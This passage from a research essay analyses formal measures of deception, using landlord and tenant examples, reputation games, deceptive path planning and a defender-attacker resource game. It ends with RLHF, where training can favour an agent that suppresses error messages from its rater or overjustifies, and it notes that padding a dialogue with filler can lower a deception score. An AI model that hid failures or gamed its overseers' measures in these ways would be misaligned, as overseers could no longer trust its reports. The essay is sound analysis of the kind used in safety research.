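That verdict is hard to accept, and it depends on choices that are easy to overlook in the firefly example, including the choice of accuracy measure. In a reader's example under *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to lie north, east, south or west. Two in three witnesses are helpful, the rest are hostile, and everyone knows this. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker then assigns probability 2/3 to south and 1/3 to north, and walks south, directly away from the object.

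The probability of the truth has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, so the seeker is better informed by the logarithmic measure. The seeker is worse informed by the Brier score, because the sum of squared errors has risen from 0.75 to 0.89. Fallis and Lewis leave the choice of measure open, so their proposal does not settle this case. Belief misalignment, with one feature for each direction, gives the same result as the logarithmic measure and scores the hostile witness as helpful.

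The analyst's other choice is how finely to divide the states. In another reader's example, 49% of people are good and truthful, 49% are bad and truthful, and 2% are bad liars who claim to be good. If the analyst uses all three types as states, a bad liar's claim raises the listener's probability for the true state from 0.02 to about 0.04. If the only states are "good" and "bad", the same lie lowers it from 0.51 to about 0.04. The second description seems better for someone choosing a friend, but only because of the decision that person faces, and the measure was supposed to work without that information.

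### Beliefs that bear on the decision

More accurate beliefs can also lead to a worse choice. Fallis and Lewis illustrate their argument with an imaginary species in which a female is equally likely to be terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, and a male chooses to mate on land, in the water or on the beach. Without a signal, he does best on average in the water. If he receives a signal that means "terrestrial or amphibious", he chooses the beach instead. When the female is amphibious, the signal raises the probability he assigns to her true type from 1/3 to 1/2, but he earns 8 instead of the 10 he would have earned in the water. The signalling system helps him on average across the three types, so this is bad luck more than exploitation, but it is still a loss under a task measure that holds the state fixed.

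Abdulhai and colleagues end their 2024 paper with the opposite case, in which a listener's beliefs get slightly worse overall but the beliefs relevant to its task reward get better. They leave open whether this is deceptive.

Suppose the landlord tells the tenant with a prior of 0.6 that the house is faulty, which is true, and also that it was built before 1900 and that a poet once lived there, which are both false. The tenant initially gave each false claim a probability of 0.5 and doesn't care about either. The error about the fault shrinks from 0.6 to 0.143, while the other two errors each grow from 0.5 to 0.9. Belief misalignment is −0.457 + 0.4 + 0.4 ≈ +0.34, so by this measure the landlord has misled the tenant. Under task reward, the landlord is altruistic because he saved the tenant 10 a month.

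One remedy is to give more weight to the features that matter to the listener. Abdulhai and colleagues say belief misalignment tracks those features, but their formula weights all features equally, even though each simulated buyer has its own preferences. If the poet and the date had a weight of 0, the landlord's message would count as an improvement.

Weights alone don't handle the case where the seller mentions only the garage of a house on a noisy street. The buyer cares about both features, so any positive weights will score the message as helpful, yet it leads her to make a visit worth −6 to her. Before the message, she overestimated the chance of a quiet street and underestimated the chance of a garage, and these mistakes partly offset each other. By correcting only the second mistake, the seller made her estimate of the visit's value worse. She had expected −0.8, an error of 5.2. After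 the message she expects about +2.9, an error of 8.9.

An analyst could therefore score the listener's belief about what an action is worth, instead of its beliefs about separate facts.

| Message | Error in the expected reward before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a garage" (true), street noisy | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| "It is sound" (false), tenant's prior 0.6 | 12 | 18.6 |
| "It is faulty" (true), with false claims about a poet and the date | 12 | 2.9 |

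Under this measure, the misleading truth about the garage and the lie that didn't change the tenant's decision both count as deception, and the poet's words do not. The analyst again needs to know the listener's rewards. Some lies also don't count as deception. If the seller falsely says that there is no garage, the buyer's expectation falls to about −3.4 and her error falls to 2.6, so the lie is scored as helpful.

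### What an observer can do with a belief

Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, score a belief by the decision it leads to. Their agent crosses a grid to one of several possible goals. An observer infers the goal from the path so far, assuming the agent roughly follows the most efficient route, and can then block a square to make the journey longer. In signalling terms, the path is the message and the observer is the listener.

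Earlier planners used only the observer's probabilities. Under *exaggeration*, the agent tries to make a false goal look more likely than the true one, and under *ambiguity* it tries to keep all the goals equally likely. Suttle and colleagues replace these with two quantities:

- The *observer value of belief* is the highest cost that the observer expects to be able to impose, given its belief.
- The *agent value of belief* is what the resulting choice actually costs the agent on the way to its true goal.

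Suppose the agent is heading for goal A, and the other possible goal is B. Blocking gate 1 makes the journey to A cost 20 and the journey to B cost 10. Blocking gate 2 does the reverse.

| Observer's probability for A | Gate the observer blocks | Observer value of belief | Agent value of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Gate 1 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.5 | Either | 15 | 20 or 10 |
| 0.2 | Gate 2 | 18 | 10 |

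An agent that minimises the observer value keeps the observer's belief at 0.5, a form of ambiguity. Minimising the agent value instead pushes that belief below 0.5, which is a form of exaggeration. The observer value is 18 both when the observer is nearly right and when it is badly misled. Like the 2025 "deceptive regret", it doesn't show whether the belief leans toward the truth or away from it, because a confident mistake looks as useful to the observer as knowledge does.

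The agent value corresponds to task reward, since the observer wants the agent's costs to be high. If the observer's belief falls from 0.8 to 0.2, it imposes a cost of 10 on the agent instead of 20, so the listener's loss is 10. Like task reward, the agent value misses changes in belief that don't change the observer's action. If the belief falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the observer still blocks gate 1 and loses nothing.

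Scoring the observer's decision keeps the agent from taking detours that don't affect that decision. In one of the two test grids, the observer could affect the journey to only two of the possible goals. The earlier exaggeration method, and the ambiguity method at one setting, still produced detours because of the other goals. These detours lengthened the path and changed the observer's probabilities, but didn't change which square the observer blocked. The planners based on the value of belief ignored the irrelevant goals.

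The numerical comparisons are less one-sided. Suttle and colleagues let each agent deceive until the observer intervened and then take the shortest remaining path. They compared the total path lengths of the new methods, the earlier methods and a cautious planner that prepares for the worst intervention. The new methods did best when the intervention came in a *critical deception window*, in which the agent's position strongly affects the observer's belief and the intervention strongly affects the agent's costs. The window ran from steps 1 to 5 in the first grid and from steps 19 to 30 in the second. Even there, the cautious planner was sometimes about as good, and the old ambiguity method did better after step 26 in the second grid. Outside the window, the earlier methods did better in the first grid and the results were mixed in the second.

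## How the length of the interaction changes the verdict

In the earlier six-month example, the tenant learned nothing from living in the faulty house. But real tenants notice damp, and when they do, the 2024 formula can classify a harmful lie as beneficial to them.

### A baseline that never learns

Suppose a damp patch appears every month in a faulty house and in half of all months in a sound one. Each patch halves the odds that the house is sound (the probability that it is sound divided by the probability that it is faulty). A month without a patch proves that the house is sound. The tenant rents while the odds are above 1, and gathers no more evidence after moving out.

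The house is faulty and the tenant's prior for "sound" is 0.6, so the odds start at 1.5. A tenant who never meets the landlord moves in, sees the first patch, lowers the odds to 0.75 and leaves with a payoff of −10. If the landlord says the house is sound, a naive tenant multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9 and starts at 13.5. Four patches lower them to 6.75, 3.4, 1.7 and 0.84, so the tenant stays for four months and ends with a payoff of −40, which is 30 lower than without the lie.

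The formula gives a different result because Abdulhai and colleagues compute the baseline from the prior at every step up to the horizon. In their baseline, the tenant still gives "sound" a probability of 0.6 after five months of damp, rents for all six months and earns −60. The listener's loss is −60 − (−40) = −20, so the landlord counts as altruistic.

| Length of the let | Total after the lie | Total alone, learning from the damp | Total alone, prior frozen | Loss if the baseline learns | Loss if the prior is frozen |
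|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 months | −40 | −10 | −40 | 30 | 0 |
| 6 months | −40 | −10 | −60 | 30 | −20 |
| 12 months | −40 | −10 | −120 | 30 | −80 |

From the fifth month on, the landlord gets credit for every month in which the damp keeps the tenant away.

The frozen prior can also make an honest landlord count as deceptive. Suppose the house is sound and the landlord says so. The tenant would leave early only after four patches in a row, which has a probability of 1/16, and so earns 15/16 × 60 + 1/16 × 40 = 58.75 on average. Without the landlord's statement, the tenant leaves after the first month half of the time and earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 35 on average, so the statement raises the average by 23.75. But a tenant with a frozen prior of 0.6 would rent for all six months and earn 60. Compared with that, the tenant who hears the truth loses 60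 − 58.75 = 1.25, so the landlord counts as deceptive by a small margin.

Scoring a landlord who says nothing would have revealed the problem. If the tenant infers nothing from silence, the score should be 0, but with the faulty house and the frozen prior it is −60 − (−10) = −50.

The lying landlord scores −20, which is still 30 worse than the silent one. The gap is unchanged because the baseline doesn't depend on what the speaker does, so freezing the prior shifts every speaker's score by the same amount for a given house, tenant and horizon. The formula therefore ranks speakers correctly in that situation, and a programmer can still use it to choose between policies. But the labels "deceptive" and "altruistic" are unreliable, as are comparisons between short and long interactions.

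The repair is to let beliefs in the baseline develop too. Let cₜ be the belief the listener would hold at step t if it had received every kind of evidence except the speaker's messages. Then

listener's loss = Σₜ E[r_L(s, aₜ) | aₜ ∼ π_L(cₜ)] − Σₜ E[r_L(s, aₜ) | mₜ ∼ π_S, aₜ ∼ π_L(bₜ)]

The analyst can't find cₜ by deleting the landlord's words from the record, because the tenant's evidence depends on the tenant's actions. Without the lie, a tenant with a prior of 0.4 would never have moved in or seen any damp. After the lie, this tenant stays for three months and loses 30. Here the frozen prior gives the right answer, because a tenant who stays away learns nothing. In a simulation, the programmer can find cₜ by running each episode a second time without the speaker.

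The formula also uses a single state s for every step, so it can't represent a change such as a house's roof failing in the third month. Writing sₜ instead solves this, as long as the baseline has its own sequence of states. The baseline needs its own sequence because a tenant who repairs the roof changes the state, which wouldn't have happened if the tenant had never moved in.

### One late lie among honest rounds

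Even with a better baseline, a total doesn't show when the harm occurred. Suppose an adviser gives a client honest advice worth 2 in each of four rounds, then tells a lie that lowers the client's payoff by 6. The client is 4 × 2 − 6 = 2 better off than without the adviser, so the listener's loss is −2 and the adviser counts as altruistic.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
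| Loss in this round alone | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 6 |
| Loss from this round to the end | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The total is the right figure for deciding whether the adviser was worth having. The per-round scores are more useful for checking whether the adviser ever deceived the client, because honest advice in other rounds can't offset a lie. The loss from a given round to the end shows whether the client should stop listening at that point. From round 3 onwards, the client would do better to leave, although the client has seen no evidence of this.

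Per-round scores are also flawed because they record harm when it happens, not when the speaker causes it. The landlord who lied about the damp house spoke only once, before the first month. Compared with a tenant who learns alone, the deceived tenant lost 0, 10, 10, 10, 0 and 0 over the six months, so all the harm came in months when the landlord said nothing. To score a message, an analyst should add up its effects over the remaining horizon, which gives a loss of 30 for this lie.

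That approach makes honest messages harder to judge. If the client would have ignored the fifth piece of advice without the other four, those four earned the client 8 but also made a loss of 6 possible. The rewards don't show whether the adviser planned this.

An analyst can also use *discounting*, which multiplies each successive round's reward by a further factor below 1. The formula of Abdulhai and colleagues does not discount, so the order of the rewards does not affect the total. With a factor of 0.8, the adviser's total rises from 2 to about 3.4, because the lie comes last and counts least. If the same adviser had lied in the first round and been honest in the next four, the discounted total would be about −1.3.

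Discounting makes sense if later rewards are worth less, or if the relationship has a 20% chance of ending after each round. In the second case, some clients leave before the adviser lies to them, and the discounted total is the right average over all clients, but it understates the harm to those who stayed. Discounting also favours speakers who can wait before they lie, which is undesirable in a measure of deception.

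The choice of horizon can hide the lie altogether. An evaluator who stops after four rounds sees a perfect adviser.

### Beliefs that change and change back

Belief misalignment has a different problem with time. If dₜ is the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth after the t-th utterance, the average change per utterance is

(1/n) [(d₁ − d₀) + (d₂ − d₁) + … + (dₙ − dₙ₋₁)] = (dₙ − d₀) / n

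Abdulhai and colleagues give both forms in their 2025 paper and point out that the shorter one takes less computation. But the steps in between cancel, so the score doesn't depend on what the listener believed in the middle of the conversation.

Suppose the landlord of a faulty house tells a naive tenant that it is sound. The tenant's probability that the house is sound rises from a prior of 0.4 to 0.857, and the tenant signs a binding six-month lease. The landlord then admits that the house is faulty. The lie multiplied the odds by 9 and the admission divides them by 9, so the probability returns to 0.4. Belief misalignment is (0.4 − 0.4)/2 = 0, although the tenant will still lose 60. If the tenant accepts the admission completely, the final distance is 0 and the score is −0.2, which would indicate that the landlord helped the tenant.

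Averaging the tenant's excess error over the whole conversation would give (0.457 + 0)/2 ≈ 0.23, which at least detects the lie. Measuring the error when the tenant signs would be better still, and gives 0.457. But the analyst then has to know when the listener commits to something, which is some of the information about decisions that belief measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

A separate problem is that dividing by the number of utterances lets a speaker lower the score by adding irrelevant remarks. A landlord who tells the lie and says nothing else scores 0.457. Adding four remarks about the weather lowers the score to 0.457/5 ≈ 0.09, though the tenant ends up with the same false belief.

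With k features and n utterances, the score can't exceed k/n. A seller who takes ten utterances to leave a well-informed buyer wrong about all five features of a house scores 0.5, the same as a seller who creates one false belief in two utterances. Abdulhai and colleagues recommend the measure especially for long dialogues, in which small misleading statements can add up. The false beliefs add up in the numerator, but dividing by n makes them count for less the longer the speaker takes to create them. The paper's house-showing dialogues averaged about 12 in length, with a standard deviation of 6.5, so this effect could easily matter in practice.

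### Why a deceptive speaker starts honestly

A speaker who wants to deceive only once should do so when the gain is largest, and needs the listener's trust then.

A landlord offers the same tenant two houses in turn, the first for one month and the second for six. Each has a 40% chance of being sound, and the tenant's monthly rewards are the same as before. By the end of the first month, the tenant knows whether the first house was sound, even without having rented it. Half of all landlords are honest. The rest are opportunists, who care only about the rent, which is worth 1 a month. The tenant knows these shares but not which kind this landlord is.

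Solving such a game starts at the end. An opportunist has nothing to protect after the second let, so will call the second house sound whatever its condition. The tenant expects this, so if μ is the tenant's probability that this landlord is honest, the tenant faces a lying rate of 1 − μ. An informed tenant stops renting when that rate exceeds 2/3, so μ must be at least 1/3 for the tenant to rent.

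If the first house is faulty, an opportunist who lies about it collects one month's rent, but the tenant finds out and won't believe anything the landlord says about the second house. An opportunist who admits the fault gives up that month's rent but keeps the tenant's trust and collects six months' rent later. The opportunist therefore earns more by telling the truth first and lying afterwards.

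The tenant therefore learns nothing about the landlord from the first round, because both kinds behave in the same way, and μ is still 1/2 at the start of the second round. The tenant rents anyway, and is right to, because the expected gain over staying away from both houses is 10. Relative to staying away, the tenant gains 4 + 24 = 28 on average with an honest landlord and loses 12 − 4 = 8 with an opportunist, and the two kinds are equally likely.

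If only one landlord in five is honest, complete honesty in the first round would leave the opportunist with too little trust to use in the second. The opportunist then admits half of the faults in the first round. An admission raises μ from 0.2 to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

which is just enough to make the tenant indifferent about the second house. If the tenant then accepts it one time in six, the opportunist expects 6 × 1/6 = 1 from an admission, the same as from lying at once. In this case, honesty does give the tenant some evidence about the landlord, because some opportunists have already given themselves away.

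*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies relationships in which one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. A speaker becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and under some conditions then benefits from exploiting that reputation. According to Morris's summary in *Political Correctness* (2001), a good adviser in Sobel's game always tells the truth, while a bad one, whose interests are opposed to the listener's, sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. Bénabou and Laroque (1992) reached the same result for advisers whose own information is unreliable.

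Reputation depends on the listener's uncertainty. If the tenant were sure that the landlord was an opportunist, nothing the landlord said about the second house would be believable. The landlord would then have no reason to be honest about the first house, so the tenant shouldn't believe that statement either. With more rounds, the same reasoning applies to every statement back to the first. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, noted that players are commonly said to seek a reputation early in a game, yet some formal analyses of finite games show no such effect. They reexamined one of these games after adding a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs. The rental example includes similar uncertainty because the landlord might be honest.

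### Honest speakers who lie early

Morris shows that a concern for reputation can also make a well-meaning adviser lie. In his model, an adviser sees a signal, 0 or 1, that is probably but not certainly correct, and reports it to a decision maker. A good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a bad one always wants a higher action, regardless of the facts. After the decision maker acts, both learn the truth, and they play a second and final round with new facts.

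In the last round a good adviser reports truthfully and a bad one always says "1". (There is also an equilibrium in which the decision maker ignores all advice, but it is less interesting.) The decision maker sets the action equal to the probability of state 1, which after the message "1" is

(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ)

where λ is the probability that the adviser is good and γ is the accuracy of the signal. With γ = 0.9, the action is about 0.63 if λ is 0.5 and about 0.83 if λ is 0.9. A better reputation makes the advice more influential, so both kinds of adviser want one.

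If first-round advice carries any information, a bad adviser says 1 more often than a good one, so saying 1 damages the adviser's reputation even when it turns out to be correct. A good adviser who sees a 1 may therefore report 0 to keep the decision maker's trust for later. If the second round matters enough to the good adviser, this temptation makes the first-round advice uninformative.

When each round is scored separately, a good adviser's false report counts as deception if it leads the decision maker to a worse action, even though the decision maker may still be better off over both rounds. The opportunist landlord, by contrast, helped the tenant first in order to do more harm later. The two speakers differ in how they intend to use the trust they gain, so neither total nor per-round scores can always distinguish them.

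In Morris's model, concern for reputation makes bad advisers less biased and helps the decision maker identify them. These benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice, so Morris doesn't conclude that listeners should ignore an adviser's record.

### Do people fall for it?

In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) tested a version of Sobel's game in the laboratory. Pairs played 20 rounds, and the fifth round counted five or ten times as much as any other. Some senders were computers that always told the truth. The others were people who earned more the further the receiver's answer was from the truth. After every round, the receiver found out whether the message had been true.

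Roughly 25% of the time, the human senders told the truth up to the key round and then lied in it. This tactic earned more than the other strategies they used. That should not happen in equilibrium, where a sender who mixes strategies must do equally well with each. Most receivers who had not yet caught the sender lying showed no special caution in the key round.

Ettinger and Jehiel could account for the results by assuming that three quarters of the players reasoned coarsely. A coarse receiver knows how often human senders lie overall, which is about half the time, and assumes that they lie at this rate in every round. Suppose 20% of senders are truthful computers. After four true messages, the coarse receiver's probability of facing a computer is

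0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁴) = 0.8

If every human sender tells the truth in the first four rounds, the correct figure is still 0.2. The coarse receiver wrongly treats honesty as equally informative whether or not the sender has a reason to be honest in that round.

### When nobody knows the last round

The last-round argument works only if both sides can foresee the last round. Suppose instead that the landlord offers the tenant a different house every month, and that after each month the relationship continues with probability δ. Everyone knows that the landlord is an opportunist. The tenant believes the landlord until the first lie and never believes him after that.

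A lie about a faulty house earns one month's rent and ends the landlord's future income. Honesty earns rent in the 40% of later months in which the house is sound. The landlord prefers honesty if

0.4 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1

which holds when δ is at least 5/7, or about 0.71. An open-ended relationship can therefore keep a known opportunist honest without any honest landlords to imitate. It doesn't have to, since a tenant who never believes the landlord gives the landlord no reason to be honest. Sobel's 1985 theory similarly offers a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts.

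High stakes can undo this. If one faulty house would bring in six months' rent at once, the landlord will be honest about it only when δ is at least 0.94. A less patient landlord would treat that house as the last round, much like the fifth round in the experiment.

Over an infinite horizon, the listener's total loss may not be finite, so the analyst has to discount it or take an average per round. A single lie that causes a loss of 6 has no effect on a long-run average, however much it mattered to the listener at the time.

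### Preparing a belief for one decision

The timing of deception is easiest to see in a game that a computer can solve exactly. Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026) study such a game in *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*. The defender knows which one of several sites is valuable, but the attacker doesn't. At each step, the attacker moves across a map while the defender sends resources to one site. The attacker sees where the resources go and updates its belief, so the defender's allocations serve as signals. Resources sent to a decoy may mislead the attacker, but they don't help protect the valuable site.

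The calculation is difficult because the attacker's belief depends on the defender's policy, and the best policy depends on that belief. If both are treated as unknowns, the equations contain products of unknowns. Pan and colleagues replace each product with a single variable, the joint probability that a given site is the real one, a given history occurs and the defender then takes a given action. This turns the problem into a *linear program*, in which the objective and all the constraints are linear, so standard software can solve it without repeatedly adjusting beliefs and policies to each other. In the worst case, the program's size grows exponentially with the horizon.

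The test game has a four-by-four grid, two sites and a horizon of 10. The attacker initially assigns probability 0.2 to site 0 and 0.8 to site 1. The defender earns 1 for each step in which it supplies the real site before the attacker reaches either site, and loses 25 if the attacker reaches the real one.

In the first step, a defender whose real site is 0 supplies site 0 with probability 0.71, and a defender whose real site is 1 does so with probability 0.16. When the attacker sees resources go to site 0, its probability for that site becomes

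(0.2 × 0.71) / (0.2 × 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.16) ≈ 0.53

On the path that Pan and colleagues examine, both kinds of defender then keep supplying site 0, so the attacker learns nothing more before it reaches the square where it has to choose. The defender's expected payoffs there are:

| Attacker's choice | Site 0 is real | Site 1 is real | Average at a belief of 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to site 0 | −19 | 1 | About −9.6 |
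| Go to site 1 | 4 | −25 | About −9.6 |

The defender has moved the attacker's belief to the point where both routes look equally good and kept it there until the attacker decides. A measure of belief change would register all the movement in the first step, several steps before it affects what the attacker does. This movement is away from the truth if site 1 is real, since the attacker's probability for site 1 has fallen from 0.8 to 0.47, and toward the truth if site 0 is real, since the probability for site 0 has risen from 0.2 to 0.53.

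Over the whole game, the defender's average payoff is −16.68, compared with −20.6 if the attacker knows the real site from the start. Pan and colleagues describe the 3.92 difference as a 19% improvement due to the defender's private information. They call the defender's strategy *purposeful deception* because the defender misleads the attacker only where doing so improves its own payoff.

The verdict changes when the baseline is acting on the prior. Pan and colleagues also tried an attacker that ignores the allocations and goes straight to the site with the higher prior. Against the same defender policy, the defender's payoff was again −16.68. The attacker therefore loses nothing on average by paying attention to the allocations, and the defender counts as neutral. But an attacker can't safely ignore the allocations every time, because a defender who expected this would always supply the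 real site and improve its payoff to −16.

These results assume that the attacker knows the prior and the defender's policy and updates correctly. The coarse receivers in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment did not update correctly, so a defender facing them could probably do better than this solution.

### Long conversations between language models

A long transcript alone is not enough evidence that language models plan this far ahead. Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of simulated dialogue and found the lowest belief misalignment in *Deal or No Deal*, a game in which two agents with private point values divide books, hats and balls. They took this as a sign that current models are less capable of sustained strategic deception, especially when it requires planning.

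Their other measures gave the opposite result. The language model that judged individual utterances classified 39.5% of those in Deal or No Deal as deceptive, the highest share of the four tasks. The dialogues were similar in length across tasks, so dividing by the number of utterances is unlikely to explain the difference. The speakers may have tried to deceive and failed to change the listener's beliefs, or the estimates of those beliefs may have been poor.

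Neither measure shows whether a model was honest early in order to deceive later, because both reduce a dialogue to one number. The tasks also give a speaker little reason to do this. A buyer decides once, at the end, whether to visit the house, and never deals with that seller again. A test of reputation-building would need several decisions with different stakes, a listener who can check earlier claims, and a separate score for each turn. It would also need newer models, because those in the paper, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, date from 2024 or earlier.

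## When the listener is a human who rates the agent

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare examples of an AI system's behaviour and say which they prefer. Developers fit a reward function to these choices and then train the system to maximise it.

A rater who sees only part of what the system did is a listener with incomplete information, and the system's behaviour is the signal. Unlike a tenant or a house buyer, the rater acts on their beliefs only by giving a rating, but the ratings determine how the system behaves later. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what kind of policy training on such ratings produces.

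### What the training rewards

In their model an agent acts for a fixed number of steps and sees the full state at each one. Let τ be the whole sequence of states, from step 0 to the horizon T. Its *true return* G(τ) is the sum of the rewards that the rater would give each state if the rater could see it. (The paper also allows discounting.)

The rater sees only a sequence of observations O(τ), such as the lines of a log file. From these the rater forms a belief B(τ′ | O(τ)), which gives a probability to every sequence τ′ that might have happened. The rater then judges the log by its *apparent return*, the return to expect under that belief:

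G_obs(τ) = Σ_τ′ B(τ′ | O(τ)) × G(τ′)

A rater comparing two logs usually prefers the one with the higher apparent return, and a larger difference makes this more likely. The probability of preferring the first log is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference)), where the difference is the first log's apparent return minus the second's and β measures how consistent the rater is. With enough comparisons, a developer can estimate these probabilities and use them to infer the differences in apparent return.

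Standard training wrongly assumes that the rater saw everything, so it treats these differences as differences in true return. The reward it learns is G_obs, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. The agent should maximise J, the average true return of its policy, but training maximises J_obs, the average apparent return.

In a blog post also titled *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang rearranges the second average to show the problem more clearly. J weights each sequence's return by how often the sequence happens, while J_obs weights it by the average probability the rater assigns to the sequence having happened. An agent can therefore raise J_obs by making the rater believe that something good happened, whether or not it did.

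### Two ways of looking better

The *overestimation error* of a sequence is G_obs − G if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. The *underestimation error* is G − G_obs if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. If each answer is either right (worth 1) or wrong (worth 0), and the rater either accepts or rejects it, the average overestimation error is the probability that the agent gives a wrong answer and the rater accepts it.

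Lang and colleagues compare a policy with a reference policy, for which they use the one with the highest true return. They define two faults:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its average apparent return are both higher than the reference policy's.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its average true return are both lower than the reference policy's.

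Both definitions depend only on effects, so an agent can meet them without intending to mislead anyone.

Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, but it takes time that could be better used. In the paper's example, a PhD student meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could report on the past week in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time on what to do next, but instead spends the whole hour proving how much work they did.

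The main theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. Under this assumption, a policy that maximises J_obs but not J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that maximises J but not J_obs.

The proof is short. A sequence can't have both errors at once, so its overestimation error minus its underestimation error always equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's sequences gives

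average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J

Replacing the truly best policy with the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side rises. The left-hand side must rise too, so overestimation increases or underestimation decreases. An increase in overestimation is deceptive inflation because J_obs is higher, and a decrease in underestimation is overjustification because J is lower.

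The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, which makes the result hard to avoid. However, it does not show how large the errors are or how often the best-looking policy differs from the best one.

### Hiding an error message

In the paper's main example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The agent can also suppress error messages. The rater sees only the log, and dislikes hidden failures more than open ones by an amount r, which is 1 in the table. If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the rater assigns probability h to a hidden failure and 1 − h to the agent having stopped after installing the drivers.

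| What happens | What the log shows | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 | 1 − 6h |
| CUDA works | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails openly | Drivers installed, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides it | Drivers installed | −5 | 1 − 6h |

A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so only failures matter to the choice between hiding and showing them. Hiding pays if the log with the missing error looks better than the log with the error:

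1 − h(5 + r) > −4, or h < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%, so training favours hiding even if the rater thinks there is an 80% chance of a hidden failure. The more the rater dislikes hidden failures, the less suspicion it takes to deter them, and with r = 5 the threshold falls to 50%.

The next table gives the average returns of three policies, first when CUDA has a 50% chance of working and h is 0.5, and then when the chance is 10% and h is 0.9.

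| Policy | True return (50%, h = 0.5) | Apparent return (50%, h = 0.5) | True return (10%, h = 0.9) | Apparent return (10%, h = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the best policy is to try CUDA and show any errors, but hiding them looks better to the human rater. Hiding them raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5, which is deceptive inflation.

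In the second case CUDA will probably fail, so the agent should stop after the drivers. But a suspicious rater reads the resulting log as a sign of a hidden failure. Training therefore favours an agent that attempts the installation openly, at an average loss of 3.5, mainly to show that it isn't hiding anything. This behaviour is called overjustification. A more trusting rater wouldn't solve the problem, because below the threshold of 5/6 training favours hiding errors instead. Whenever the chance of success is above 0 but below 1/3, stopping is the best choice but never looks best to the rater, because an agent that hides its errors leaves the same log when the installation fails and a better one when it succeeds.

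These results depend on the rater's belief staying the same whatever the agent does. A rater who knew that the agent always tried CUDA and hid errors would read a log without CUDA as a certain failure. With h = 1, the apparent return of hiding in the first case is 3, which is its true return. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for any rater who knows the agent's policy and the environment and applies Bayes' rule correctly. Such a rater may misjudge individual sequences, but the errors cancel on average. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, and a rater who already knew the policy could estimate its average return without a log.

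The agent in this example signals through what it does and never tells the rater anything, because observations in the model depend only on the state. "CUDA failed and the error was suppressed" is a separate state that leaves nothing in the log. Lang and colleagues leave out agents that report on their own work, such as an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely says the savings are growing. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) uses a more general model in which the human's observations can also depend directly on the actions of both the human and the assistant. An analyst could fit a report into the simpler model by treating the text on the screen as part of the state, but would then have to specify how much the rater believes it.

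### Why the reference is the best policy

In the podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the paper's authors, discusses the reference policy with Filan. He and his coauthors had considered letting analysts choose any reference policy. One of their thought experiments compared an agent that does nothing with one that reads a phone book aloud. The agent that does nothing leaves people less well informed about what is on page 79, but few would call it deceptive. They avoid classifying it as deceptive by counting only beliefs about reward, and by comparing the agent with one that does the task well instead of one that teaches as much as possible.

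Emmons also thought that the theorem would probably fail for an arbitrary reference policy, and the installation example shows that it can. Suppose the reference agent always tries CUDA without the drivers, fails, and hides the error. Its true return is −6. If the rater gives a hidden failure a probability of 0.5 here too, the reference agent's apparent return is −3 and its overestimation error is 3. The agent that installs the drivers and then hides any CUDA errors has a higher true return and an overestimation error of only 1.5. Neither agent is underestimated, so the agent that installs the drivers shows neither fault relative to this reference.

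The proof works for other reference policies, as long as the reference is actually better than the trained policy but looks worse. So an analyst who doesn't know the best policy could use a reasonably good one.

Filan points out that using the best policy as the baseline still has a drawback. If the best policy keeps people well informed as a by-product, an agent that merely fails to do so can count as deceptive. Whether an agent counts as deceptive also depends on how badly the rater reasons. Emmons imagines someone who sees a robot open a fridge and concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. He argues that the definition fits ordinary usage best when training selected the behaviour because it produced the false belief.

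### The gap and the listener's loss

The central quantity is the gap between the return the rater believes they received and the actual return. Abdulhai and colleagues instead measure the difference between the actual returns with and without the speaker. For the tenant with a prior of 0.6 who rents the faulty house, the loss by their measure is 0 whether the landlord lies or says nothing, but the gap is 18.6 a month after the lie and 12 after silence.

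The gap is therefore large even when the landlord has had no influence, so separating the speaker's contribution from the listener's ignorance requires a reference policy. If the reference is a landlord who warns the tenant, the tenant stays away and the gap is 0, so even the silent landlord shows deceptive inflation. This standard is demanding, like Sobel's comparison with a better message.

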